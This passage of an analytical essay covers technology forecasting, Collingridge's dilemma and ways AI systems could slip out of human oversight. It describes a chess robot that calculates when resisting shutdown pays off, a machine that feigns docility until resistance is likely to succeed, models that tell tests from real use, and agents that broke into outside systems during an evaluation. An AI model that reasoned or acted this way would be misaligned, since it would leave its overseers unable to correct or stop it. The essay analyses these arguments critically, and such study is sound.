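Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, apparently because unusual years tend to come in runs. They added a single correction for this, chosen to fit the errors, and the formula's predictions then matched the errors well for nearly every forecast length. This let them attach probabilities to forecasts, and they estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

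The choice of technologies behind these impressive results makes forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They used each technology's complete record to decide which to drop. In 1960 nobody had such a record for nuclear power, and expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for decades. According to Our World in Data, most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, don't follow Wright's law.

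Agreement between the two laws is weak confirmation of a forecast, because their errors have usually had the same direction and a similar size, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Forecasters also cannot simply correct for a known bias, because the direction of the error has varied. Farmer and Lafond found that progress over long periods was slightly slower than predicted, whereas *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and models expected.

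Predicting which new technologies will matter is even harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined 40 technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005 as likely to have a profound impact soon. Of the 33 that were specific enough to assess, four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and fourteen had sales below $100 million. The magazine had not picked eight other technologies whose sales had passed $10 billion, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets.

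Sales in 2015 are a crude measure, though. One of the picks for 2001 was natural language processing, the use of computers to handle ordinary language, which had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion in 2015. The chatbots of the 2020s came from that field, so the editors picked an important technology but expected its impact too early. A government using such a list might have monitored the right laboratories for fifteen years and then stopped before the chatbots appeared.

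### Are inventions inevitable?

Some writers think people can foresee more than costs because many inventions are inevitable. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, who studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber, argued in 1961 that such cases are the rule in science. He thought many discoveries only seem solitary because other researchers working on the same problem abandon their work when someone else publishes first.

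The usual explanation is that an invention becomes possible once its components exist, and by then several people are working on the same problem. Suppose 20 independent teams each have a 10% chance of success within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Suppose 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of inventing a technology. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.88. Stopping one team reduces it only to about 0.86, but if a government could stop 18 of them, it would fall to 0.19. Simultaneous invention therefore shows that individual inventors are replaceable, though a government might still be able to prevent the invention, especially if it requires equipment that few teams can get.

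Cases of simultaneous invention are also a biased sample. They show that some inventions were likely, but nobody can make a comparable list of inventions that were possible but never made.

Kevin Kelly combines the evidence of simultaneous invention with the claim that technology rarely goes backwards. *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on his blog The Technium, gives a few exceptions, such as the loss of the Byzantine weapon Greek fire. It also describes the economist Brian Arthur's computer model, in which simple logic circuits combine at random into more complex ones. Similar circuits appear in each run, which Kelly takes as evidence that the patterns are inevitable. However, Arthur had specified in advance which functions counted as useful. The model is some evidence that inventors with the same needs will find similar solutions, but not that people were bound to have those needs.

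Nick Bostrom proposes a broader claim, the technological completion conjecture. Unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, he suggests, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order they will do so, so a government could accept it and still try to develop defences before weapons. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any missing capability will come later. And it assumes that people couldn't permanently avoid one line of research while continuing with the rest.

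Even if these arguments succeeded, they would support one premise of the argument about posthumans, that nobody steers technical change, but weaken another, that nobody can foresee its results. An observer can easily foresee a technology and still be unable to stop it. A coal company that read the solar forecasts in 2013 could plan for cheap panels, but it couldn't prevent factories around the world from making them.

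### The record on AI

Recent forecasts of AI can be tested soon. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours.

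On 8 May METR's highest figure was already 3 hours 6 minutes, so the median forecast implied a rise of only 18 minutes in almost eight months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate it would reach about 11 hours by the end of December.

By early October, no reliable later figure had settled the question. METR published a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider it robust. The panel might even turn out to be right about the published number only because of the limits of METR's tests. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks don't allow reliable measurements above 16 hours, so it may be unable to record much further progress even if models continue to improve.

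The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 50% reliability. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Extending the older trend might have worked better than asking experts, but it would also have underestimated progress.

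An accurate forecast of a model's abilities would not predict how the model will use them. A time horizon measures success on tasks that people assign. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI could have learned from a good forecast of their skill that they might be able to do this, but not that they would try. An overseer can still use such a forecast to prepare for everything a system is able to do.

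Forecasts of a system's abilities are less useful for predicting its independence, which depends on what it still needs people to supply. METR's figures don't measure those needs.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Better forecasts matter more if people can't wait for a technology to cause harm and then correct it. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its harm to justify doing so. Later they know about the harm, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

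The two problems have a common cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only when people use a technology on a large scale and build other things around it. Those other things also make the technology hard to change.

One of Collingridge's examples was lead in petrol. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Petrol companies began to sell leaded fuel in 1923. It then became entrenched in roughly four steps:

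1. Carmakers built engines that compressed the fuel more, which made them more powerful and efficient but required petrol that resisted knocking.
2. Refineries used lead to meet this requirement because it was cheaper than equipment for making better petrol without it.
3. Drivers bought millions of cars designed for the fuel.
4. Removing the lead then meant changing refineries and engines together, while older cars stayed on the road.

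If cars last 12 years on average, many drivers will still need the old fuel a decade after every new car can run without it. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

This history clearly supports the claim that control becomes slow and expensive, but it fits the claim about early ignorance less well. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a plant in New Jersey. Public health experts warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes might poison people gradually, but they lacked proof of harm at low doses.

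They were also at a disadvantage in disputes over the evidence, because Robert Kehoe, a scientist funded by the lead industry, dominated research on the subject for decades. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge used "Kehoe problem" to describe a field in which a few experts control the research, and that Kehoe's findings had led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The delay was therefore partly due to who had the power to decide what counted as knowledge, and better forecasting alone wouldn't have removed it.

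### Keeping decisions easy to correct

Collingridge proposed choosing technologies that are cheap to correct if problems emerge, instead of relying on accurate forecasts. He recommended keeping alternatives available and watching for mistakes even after a technology is well established. He was wary of projects with long construction times, large units, high capital costs and specialized infrastructure.

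Suppose an electricity company can build one large power station for £5 billion or 50 small ones for £110 million each. If it needs all the power, the small stations cost £500 million more. If demand turns out to be half what it expected, it can stop after 25 small ones and spend £2.75 billion instead of £5 billion. The extra cost of the small stations works like an insurance premium against overestimating demand.

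With petrol, this approach might have meant keeping alcohol in use as an alternative to lead, since engineers in the 1920s knew that it also reduced knocking. Refineries and carmakers would then have depended less on lead when the evidence against it grew. But the companies that profited from leaded fuel had little reason to pay for an alternative.

Genus and Stirling think later writers too often cite Collingridge's dilemma without using the rest of his work, especially his ideas about making experts and institutions accountable. They recommend judging a technology partly by qualities people can see now, such as openness and reversibility, instead of relying on predictions of its effects. But they criticize him for not explaining who should have a say or how weaker groups could influence powerful ones. They add that small, reversible steps may be too slow for urgent problems such as climate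 change.

Reversibility is harder to judge than openness because it requires predicting what people will be able to do later. This makes the remedy difficult to apply to a system that could escape correction altogether. Once a government had decided to ban leaded petrol, refineries could stop adding the lead, and their equipment did not start adding it again automatically. That change was expensive, but changing a desert plant that repaired every circuit its engineers cut might be impossible at any acceptable cost.

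According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's answer would be to avoid decisions that people can't take in small steps. That isn't enough, because small steps can add up to an irreversible change. The plant's owners might let its workshop make bearings one year, solar panels the next, and then lubricant and its own tools. They could reverse any of these decisions while they still controlled the site, but after the last one, the plant might be able to undo whatever they tried.

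The remedy works better if the owners ask before each step whether they could still reverse all the earlier ones. They might decide, for example, that the plant must never make its own lubricant. Its six barrels would last three years, which might be far too long to wait in an emergency. If the owners kept only half a barrel on site, the plant would stop within about three months of the last delivery, unless it had found a substitute.

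This protection also means that a blocked road could stop the plant when nothing was wrong with it. A competitor that kept larger stocks would avoid the problem. Collingridge recognized that competition makes technologies harder to correct, because it leaves firms with fewer options and discourages them from questioning their course. A careful owner can therefore keep one plant correctable but can't make other owners do the same.

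Releasing an engineered microbe may be the only step that matters, so any safeguard has to be in place beforehand. In 2015 two American research teams reported that they had altered bacteria to depend on amino acids not found in nature. The bacteria could grow in a laboratory that supplied these amino acids but not in ordinary soil. Biologists couldn't add this dependence to a microbe that had already spread.

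## How systems could withdraw from oversight

Functional autonomy and oversight can vary independently, so people can lose control of a system that depends on them and keep control of one that can maintain itself. In the case of the altered bacteria, dependence allowed control, because the bacteria couldn't live without an amino acid that their makers could withhold.

| | People can observe, correct and stop it | People can't |
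|---|---|---|
| It depends on human supplies | A tool, such as an electric drill | An unsupervised system that still runs on human supplies, such as a computer worm |
| It maintains itself | A monitored wild population, such as bison in a reserve | Full disconnection, such as a desert plant that repairs itself faster than engineers can shut it down |

Functional autonomy is not enough for a system to withdraw from human oversight. Bison in a reserve, for example, find their own grass and raise their own calves, but rangers can still count them, treat the sick ones and, if necessary, shoot the whole herd.

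A computer worm can escape human control while still depending entirely on people. Conficker, which began to spread in November 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years after a coalition of companies and researchers had cut many copies off from the people who made it. Switching off every infected computer would have stopped the worm, but those computers belonged to other people, who needed them or didn't know they were infected.

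Full disconnection requires more than Roden's disconnection. An industrial plant in the desert could act outside the Wide Human, and so be disconnected in Roden's sense, while an inspector could still shut it down. Full disconnection amounts to withdrawal only if the plant's overseers still want control.

The last step of the argument about control still requires a reason why people couldn't stop a posthuman system once they recognized it. Writers have looked for that reason in the speed and superior ability of machines, competition between machines, and the replacement of people.

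### Speed

Wiener's argument of 1960 doesn't require a machine to be more intelligent than its overseers. In outline, it is:

1. A machine can act much faster than people.
2. People may eventually understand everything it does, but perhaps only long after it has finished.
3. To correct it, they need timely information about what it is doing, as well as the power to intervene.
4. Their correction may therefore come too late.

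Wiener explains the third step by describing patients with locomotor ataxia. Their muscles may be healthy, but they can't stand up because they don't get information about the position of their limbs. An overseer with a working off switch has a similar problem if she doesn't know when to press it.

He also gives the example of a driver who hits a wall before he can react. At 100 kilometres an hour, someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake. But a slow process can cause the same trouble. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at full capacity, and its owner learns only afterwards that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory made 50,000 unwanted bottles a day, he would own about 9 million of them. What matters is whether

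time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

The main objection is that another machine can react in time. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell steeply within minutes, partly because computers were trading with one another. An automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No human official could have assessed the market and made that decision so quickly.

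Wiener could reply that an automatic brake responds only to conditions that somebody has specified. In his example of a machine that learned war from games, a brake that stopped the machine whenever it was losing on points would not stop it from destroying the country while winning on points. This is why he thought people should be quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting anything fast and irrevocable. However, overseers don't have to foresee every kind of harm if they limit the machine to as many actions per hour as they can follow. The drawback is that this slows the machine down, and people often use machines for their speed. A bank that had a clerk approve every card payment, for example, would lose its customers because payments would take too long.

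Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program that Wiener used as an example, thought Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified". He wrote this in a comment on another of Wiener's papers, where he also said that computers were a million times faster than the brain (Samuel, 1981). This is good evidence that speed alone doesn't put a machine beyond control. It is weaker evidence about irrevocable actions, because most of the computers Samuel had in mind did work that people could check and correct, such as keeping accounts.

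Vinge used speed to argue that people couldn't safely confine a machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who he argued would surely think of a way out. But thinking faster doesn't speed up anything outside. If a guard took one minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost two years to the prisoner. And if the house had no weak point, the prisoner wouldn't find one even in 19,000 years. Vinge himself thought a mind that was merely fast would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

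Speed can therefore cause a lapse in oversight, and a lapse can be disastrous. But a system has withdrawn from oversight only if its overseers are still unable to control it after they have caught up with events.

### Superior ability and conflicting aims

The British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could stay ahead of people permanently. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

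Wiener had already given a reason to doubt this condition. He wrote that slave owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help them and also completely subservient, but that nobody can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He suspected that many clever Greek slaves had ended up directing their Roman masters. The comparison is imperfect, because a Greek slave had wanted things before anyone enslaved him, whereas a machine's aims might all come from its makers.

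The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that this wouldn't make a machine docile. Combined with Good's idea, their argument is roughly:

1. A machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity.
2. It would choose its actions to achieve some goal.
3. It would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switched it off or changed the goal.
4. It would therefore try to prevent people from doing either, unless its designers had taken care to avoid this.
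5. Because it was more capable than its overseers, it would succeed.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it will play no more games, so by its own standard almost anything is better than being unplugged. He expects it to treat barriers as further problems to solve, including barriers meant to stop it from changing its own program. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes such tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he doesn't claim that they are unavoidable.

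Samuel rejected the second step in 1960, in a reply to Wiener. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". But Omohundro's argument requires only subsidiary intentions. Nobody has to program the chess robot to preserve itself, because staying switched on is a means to playing chess, which its programmer did ask for.

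Whether such a robot has reason to resist depends on its situation. Suppose it wants there to be as many games of chess as possible. Let *V* be the number it expects if it stays on and *W* the number it expects if its owner switches it off. Resistance has a probability *p* of succeeding and costs *c* games. The robot has reason to resist if

p(V − W) > c

If *V* is 1,000, *W* is 0, *c* is 20 and *p* is only 5%, the left side is 50, which is greater than *c*, so resistance is worthwhile. But if the owner plans to replace the robot with a faster one that will play 3,000 games, *W* is greater than *V*, and the old robot has reason to help with the switch. If the robot's task was to play one game and the game is over, *V* and *W* are equal, and it has no reason to resist.

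The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the third and fourth steps. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources.

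To test the claim more generally, in *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from the set of all possible desires. He asks whether, when the agent has *n* options, we should expect any of them to have a better than 1/*n* chance of being chosen. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, but he does find one towards options that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires as they are, or give it more choices later. These biases may be slight, since with ten options even a probability of 11% would count as one. Gallow concludes that they offer at best weak support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

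Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, because Bostrom thinks intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. But companies choose goals deliberately. They want systems that can run a business or a research programme for years, and such goals make the difference between *V* and *W* large. One of the biases Gallow confirms, towards protecting present desires, also matters for oversight, because overseers need to be able to correct a system as well as stop it. A system with this bias may resist correction even if it is indifferent to its own survival.

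The fifth step treats greater ability as if it guaranteed a stronger position. A grandmaster who starts without her queen can lose to a decent club player. Overseers who control a machine's electricity, supplies and access to the outside world have a similar advantage, at least until the machine finds other suppliers. The containment theorem rules out a perfect test for harmful programs, but overseers can keep control without one.

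The machine's weak position could still mislead people. In the earlier example, the chess robot had reason to resist when its chance of success was 5%. At 1%, the expected gain would be only 10 games, less than the 20 it would lose by resisting, so it would let its owner switch it off. An owner who saw it comply a hundred times might conclude that it was docile, even though it complied only because resistance was unlikely to succeed. This would explain why people might recognize the danger too late, as the argument about control requires. This explanation assumes that the robot understands its situation well enough to wait. The owner could test for this behaviour by staging a situation in which resistance seemed likely to succeed, but a robot that recognized the staging would still comply.

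### Selection

Competition could weaken oversight even if no machine had aims that conflicted with ours. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous version.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that beings who spent time on play, art and friendship might lose out to others who devoted all their resources to work and reproduction. He thought only global coordination could reliably prevent this, since anyone who held back alone would be overtaken.

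Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary theory to present-day companies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection doesn't require genes. It occurs wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all of these conditions, because developers build many versions, base new ones on those that succeed, and abandon the rest. Applied to oversight, the argument is:

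1. AI systems differ in how much human checking they receive.
2. Checking costs time and money, so systems that receive less of it are often cheaper and faster.
3. Companies copy what works for their competitors.
4. The share of systems that people hardly check will therefore grow, whatever anyone intends.

Suppose two lenders use the same software to assess loans. One has its staff review every decision, so its customers wait two days. The other reviews nothing and answers in two minutes. If most customers prefer the quick answer, the careful lender must review fewer decisions or lose business.

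If unchecked systems have an advantage *s* each year, the ratio of unchecked to checked systems after *n* years is

R(n) = R(0) × (1 + s)^n

If 1% of systems are unchecked at the start and their advantage raises the ratio of unchecked to checked systems by 10% a year, they become the majority after about 48 years. If it raises the ratio by 50% a year, this takes about 11 years. But a law that made unchecked systems as expensive as checked ones would keep their share at 1%, and a heavier penalty would reduce it.

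The best objection is that people do the selecting. Over thousands of years, breeders turned wolves into obedient dogs, and buyers of AI also want obedient products. Software that insulted customers would sell less. Selection by people could therefore make machines easier to control.

Defenders of the argument can answer that people select only on what they see. Doctors use antibiotics to kill harmful bacteria, but any resistant bacteria survive and multiply. Similarly, a company that scraps every system it catches cheating may be left with both systems that don't cheat and systems that cheat undetected. Buyers may also have little reason to care about harm to others, and the steamboat passengers kept buying tickets even when they were the ones at risk.

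With this reply, the argument plausibly explains how oversight could decline, but it doesn't show systems withdrawing from it. A system that needs little checking may not resist being checked, and the quick lender could start reviewing its decisions again tomorrow. Hendrycks doesn't consider the outcome inevitable, and recommends building safer motives into AI systems, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

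### Displacement

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues are more concerned about people's ability to start checking again. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose control of their own institutions through many small changes, without any sudden seizure of power by a machine. In outline:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
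2. AI could come to fill most of these roles.
3. Institutions that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't.
4. As institutions need people less, people will lose much of their power to influence them.
5. People may then be unable to reverse the change, even if they want to.

A general strike can bring down a government if workers produce 90% of the country's output, but the government can ignore them if they produce only 5%. People could lose this kind of leverage in several areas at once. For example, a population that had lost its economic power might look to the state for protection when the state no longer depended on its taxes.

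In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, a system called Economics 2.0 calculates supply and demand too quickly for anyone with an ordinary personal consciousness to take part. As Roden explains, a record of bids and requests between software agents takes the place of a personal point of view, and the system grinds up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Humans, and even their enhanced descendants, become redundant. Roden adds that Stross, having invented Economics 2.0, could simply decide that it was dreadful, whereas people who met real posthumans might find them much harder to judge. Economics 2.0 also displaces people while running too fast for them to take part, so the novel doesn't show that slow replacement would be enough to end human oversight.

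One objection is that institutions also serve people whose work they don't need. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, although most no longer work. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil but still answers to its voters. Laws, elections and ownership can protect people who have no economic leverage.

These examples are only partly reassuring. Pensioners share their legal rights with workers, so a government would find it hard to take the vote away from one group alone. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, while rulers in several other oil states have used the revenue to avoid depending on their citizens. The comparison suggests that people may keep strong rights if they secure them before losing their economic importance, but may have nothing to bargain with if they wait until afterwards.

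Another difficulty is that someone may still be in charge. If five shareholders own the machines that replace everyone else, most people have lost control, but the machines haven't withdrawn from the shareholders' oversight. Kulveit and colleagues' argument leads to withdrawal only if owners and officials also become unable to correct the systems they nominally direct. Competition might cause this, for instance if any owner who overruled the machines quickly went bankrupt.

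Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose control even to machines that served them perfectly. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them well. His argument has four assumptions:

1. People can decide freely, and nothing could adequately compensate them for losing this autonomy.
2. AI will become better than people at a wide range of tasks.
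3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it no longer makes sense to decide for themselves and get worse results.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will resist human ones.

The first and third assumptions don't fit together well. If nothing can compensate people for losing their autonomy, they have a strong reason to keep making their own decisions, even bad ones. Krook's best answer is that people give up autonomy gradually. Someone might let a program choose her dinner, then her job and finally her vote, because each step saves her some trouble. The fourth assumption adds outside pressure. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover anyone who drives her own car.

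In Krook's scenario, people gladly give up oversight, so it isn't withdrawal at first. It would become withdrawal if they later wanted oversight back and couldn't regain it. He expects them to lose skills such as critical thinking through lack of practice. A hospital whose doctors hadn't read a scan for twenty years would struggle to tell whether its software had started making mistakes. It could avoid this by having some doctors keep reading scans, as airlines have pilots practise landing by hand, but it would have to pay for work that usually seemed unnecessary.

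### The sceptics' case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human control. They reject the view that AI is a rival people must contain.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. The later stages are slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity didn't rise much until the 1920s, after they had rearranged their factories to suit the new machines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, so people should have time to notice problems and correct them.

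Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. An AI system may be extremely good at solving problems, but its power to act depends on the permissions, money and equipment that people give it. People can use AI too, so the proper comparison is between a machine and people with good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. The methods, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, are familiar from other industries.

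They answer Omohundro by arguing that a machine that pursued its goals so single-mindedly would have failed many simpler tests first. If an assistant stole a car because someone had asked for milk as soon as possible, nobody would put it in charge of a power station. They make a similar point about competition, arguing that carelessness is often bad for business. For example, California suspended the permits of the self-driving car company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service, while Waymo, a more cautious competitor, expanded.

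On this view, people lose control of a technology mainly through bad decisions about how to use it. Samuel made a similar point when he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society resilient enough to withstand failures and recover from them. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

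In later writing, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained that calling AI a "normal technology" doesn't mean it is unimportant or predictable. In a joint article with some of the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which people rapidly lose control of AI, they agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether and when such systems will arrive, and less about what would happen if they did.

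The sceptics are most persuasive when they argue that intelligence does not by itself imply control. They also rightly treat oversight as work that people can do well or badly. But slow adoption by customers does not protect people from a system that a laboratory can run on its own computers, with broad access, long before a hospital would consider buying it. Other industries also learned from accidents that left most people alive and the technology under control. A crashed aircraft cannot interfere with the investigation, but if a system could prevent its own correction, its overseers might not get a chance to learn from their mistake.

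Simple tests may also fail to reveal a dangerous goal. The chess robot might fetch milk without incident for years because it had no opportunity to gain by misbehaving. Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual approach would detect the problem only if the robot's situation changed slowly enough that its early attempts to misbehave failed harmlessly.

### Evidence from AI

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The 2026 edition concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in some of them, such as working without help. The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The report also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real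 use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

Later in the year, AI agents acted on outside organizations' systems without authorization while laboratories were testing them. The laboratories then contained the agents. OpenAI described these events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

These agents belong in the top row of the table because they ran on computers and electricity that people supplied. Their overseers could stop them but didn't at first know that they needed to, much like Wiener's patients, who had healthy muscles but no sense of where their limbs were. Until the overseers found out, the agents were close to the unsupervised system in the right-hand column. Once contained, they belonged with the electric drill again.

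The cases are good evidence that a laboratory can fail to notice what its own agents are doing. They aren't evidence of functional autonomy, since the agents did nothing to supply or repair the machines they ran on. They also don't establish that the agents had lasting aims of their own. An agent that breaks into a computer during a security test may be pursuing its assigned task by unapproved means, which would fit Samuel's description of subsidiary intentions. The laboratories' success in containing these agents is only weak evidence that they could contain more capable ones, particularly since the known cases leave out any incidents that went unnoticed.

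## Whether to prevent or create posthumans

People about to make a posthuman might have to ask whether it would be better off free, and whether its existence would be good or bad for everyone else. Nobody had to ask the first question about the agents that the laboratories contained.

### The posthuman impasse

Roden thinks people have at least a provisional duty to assess what their technical activities may lead to. If those activities may lead to posthumans, he sees two policies. People can "account" for posthumans by assessing the ethics of helping to create them, or "discount" them by considering only the consequences for humans and modestly enhanced humans. Discounting is irresponsible, because the stakes are very high and our actions would help cause the outcome. Accounting may be impossible, because posthumans might be too different from us for human standards to apply. Roden calls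 this dilemma the posthuman impasse.

One of his examples develops Vinge's suggestion that closely connected minds might have no lasting self. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that our kind of selfhood depends on having sense organs and muscles in a single body. A swarm of machines that pooled their perceptions might therefore have experiences without any sense that these belonged to someone. In many ethical theories it matters whether a being can suffer, and in liberal theories it also matters whether it can choose how to live. The swarm might be unable to think of itself as having a life that could go well or badly, so it isn't clear what to look for when assessing that life.

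An assessment must also cover what posthumans would do to people, which is easier to judge. Dismantling a city for its metal would be terrible for the residents, whatever the swarm's experiences were like. Roden accepts that some disconnections could be very bad for humans. It is harder to judge whether posthumans' own lives could be valuable enough to make up for such losses. He warns against assuming that a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than the reverse.

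In 2010, Roden had put the problem more strongly, arguing that transhumanists, who judge technology by values such as personal autonomy, seemed to have a duty "to evaluate the unevaluable". By 2013 he saw no reason to think that posthumans would be impossible to evaluate in principle. People fail to understand many things they could understand in better conditions, and one condition for understanding posthumans might be that they exist.

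### Making posthumans in order to assess them

Roden's way out of the impasse can be set out in five steps:

1. Human technical activity might produce posthumans.
2. People should try to assess the results of what they do.
3. Nobody can assess posthumans before they exist, because disconnection is diachronically emergent.
4. Once posthumans exist, people may be able to assess them.
5. People therefore have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, where this would make posthumans easier to understand.

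Roden supports the fourth step by suggesting that wordless thinkers who could still talk with us might act as interpreters. He also mentions Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which "applied theologians" study godlike beings from observatories at the edge of the Milky Way.

The second step doesn't support the conclusion by itself. A cook should learn whether an unfamiliar mushroom is safe before she serves it, but she can also leave it in the woods. Similarly, people who decide not to make posthumans don't need to know what posthuman life would be like.

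Roden's best reply is that posthumans may arise whatever any one person decides, so it would be useful to study some early. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that precaution presupposes some control over the process that leads to posthumans. Creating them deliberately requires less control than preventing them, because a single laboratory could succeed even if every other capable laboratory held back. Roden can therefore consistently doubt that people can prevent posthumans and still advise them to make some. But his advice is dangerous for the same reason, since one laboratory that followed it could impose posthumans on everyone else.

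*Posthuman Life* gives a more practical reason for becoming posthuman. As 根村 explains, its ethics describes a problem and doesn't issue commands. The problem is how beings that depend on a technical system nobody controls can keep their functional autonomy. They can't know what they will have to adapt to, so they have an interest in being as powerful and flexible as possible. Just as a fisherman whose port may close would do well to learn another trade, people in a fast-changing technical world might do well to acquire new bodies or new ways of thinking.

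Roden values this flexibility only in such circumstances, not for its own sake, so the argument weakens the more people can steer technology. It also gives people a reason to alter themselves, but not to create other beings. 根村 adds that we can choose whether to adopt this ethics.

### The precautionary principle

Roden considers the objection that making posthumans would violate the precautionary principle. Every version of the principle places a heavier burden of proof on defenders of an activity that might do extensive harm than on its critics. Nobody can show in advance that a disconnection will go well, so the principle seems to forbid seeking one.

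Roden distinguishes a strict version of the precautionary principle from a moderate one. The strict version forbids any technical choice whose long-term effects are at all uncertain. But people depend on technology, so giving it up has uncertain effects too. A country that closed its data centres to prevent a posthuman from arising might also shut down its hospitals and banks. The strict version would therefore forbid the country both to keep its data centres and to close them. Following Allen Buchanan, Roden concludes that the strict version defeats itself.

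The moderate version of the precautionary principle requires reasonable evidence of possible harm before anyone takes precautions. Roden thinks this evidence would appear only once a disconnection was in prospect. Anyone who wants to act on the evidence must therefore put themselves in a position to see it, so he concludes that a reasonable precautionary principle is compatible with trying to create posthumans.

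He is right about the strict version, but his conclusion about the moderate one goes too far. If the warning signs appear just before a disconnection, a cautious person has reason to approach that point under close observation and then stop. The desert plant's owners could do this by letting it make everything except lubricant. They would then know that the plant could become independent, but they would not have let it. They would not know what an independent plant's life was like, if it was like anything, but the precautionary principle doesn't require them to find out.

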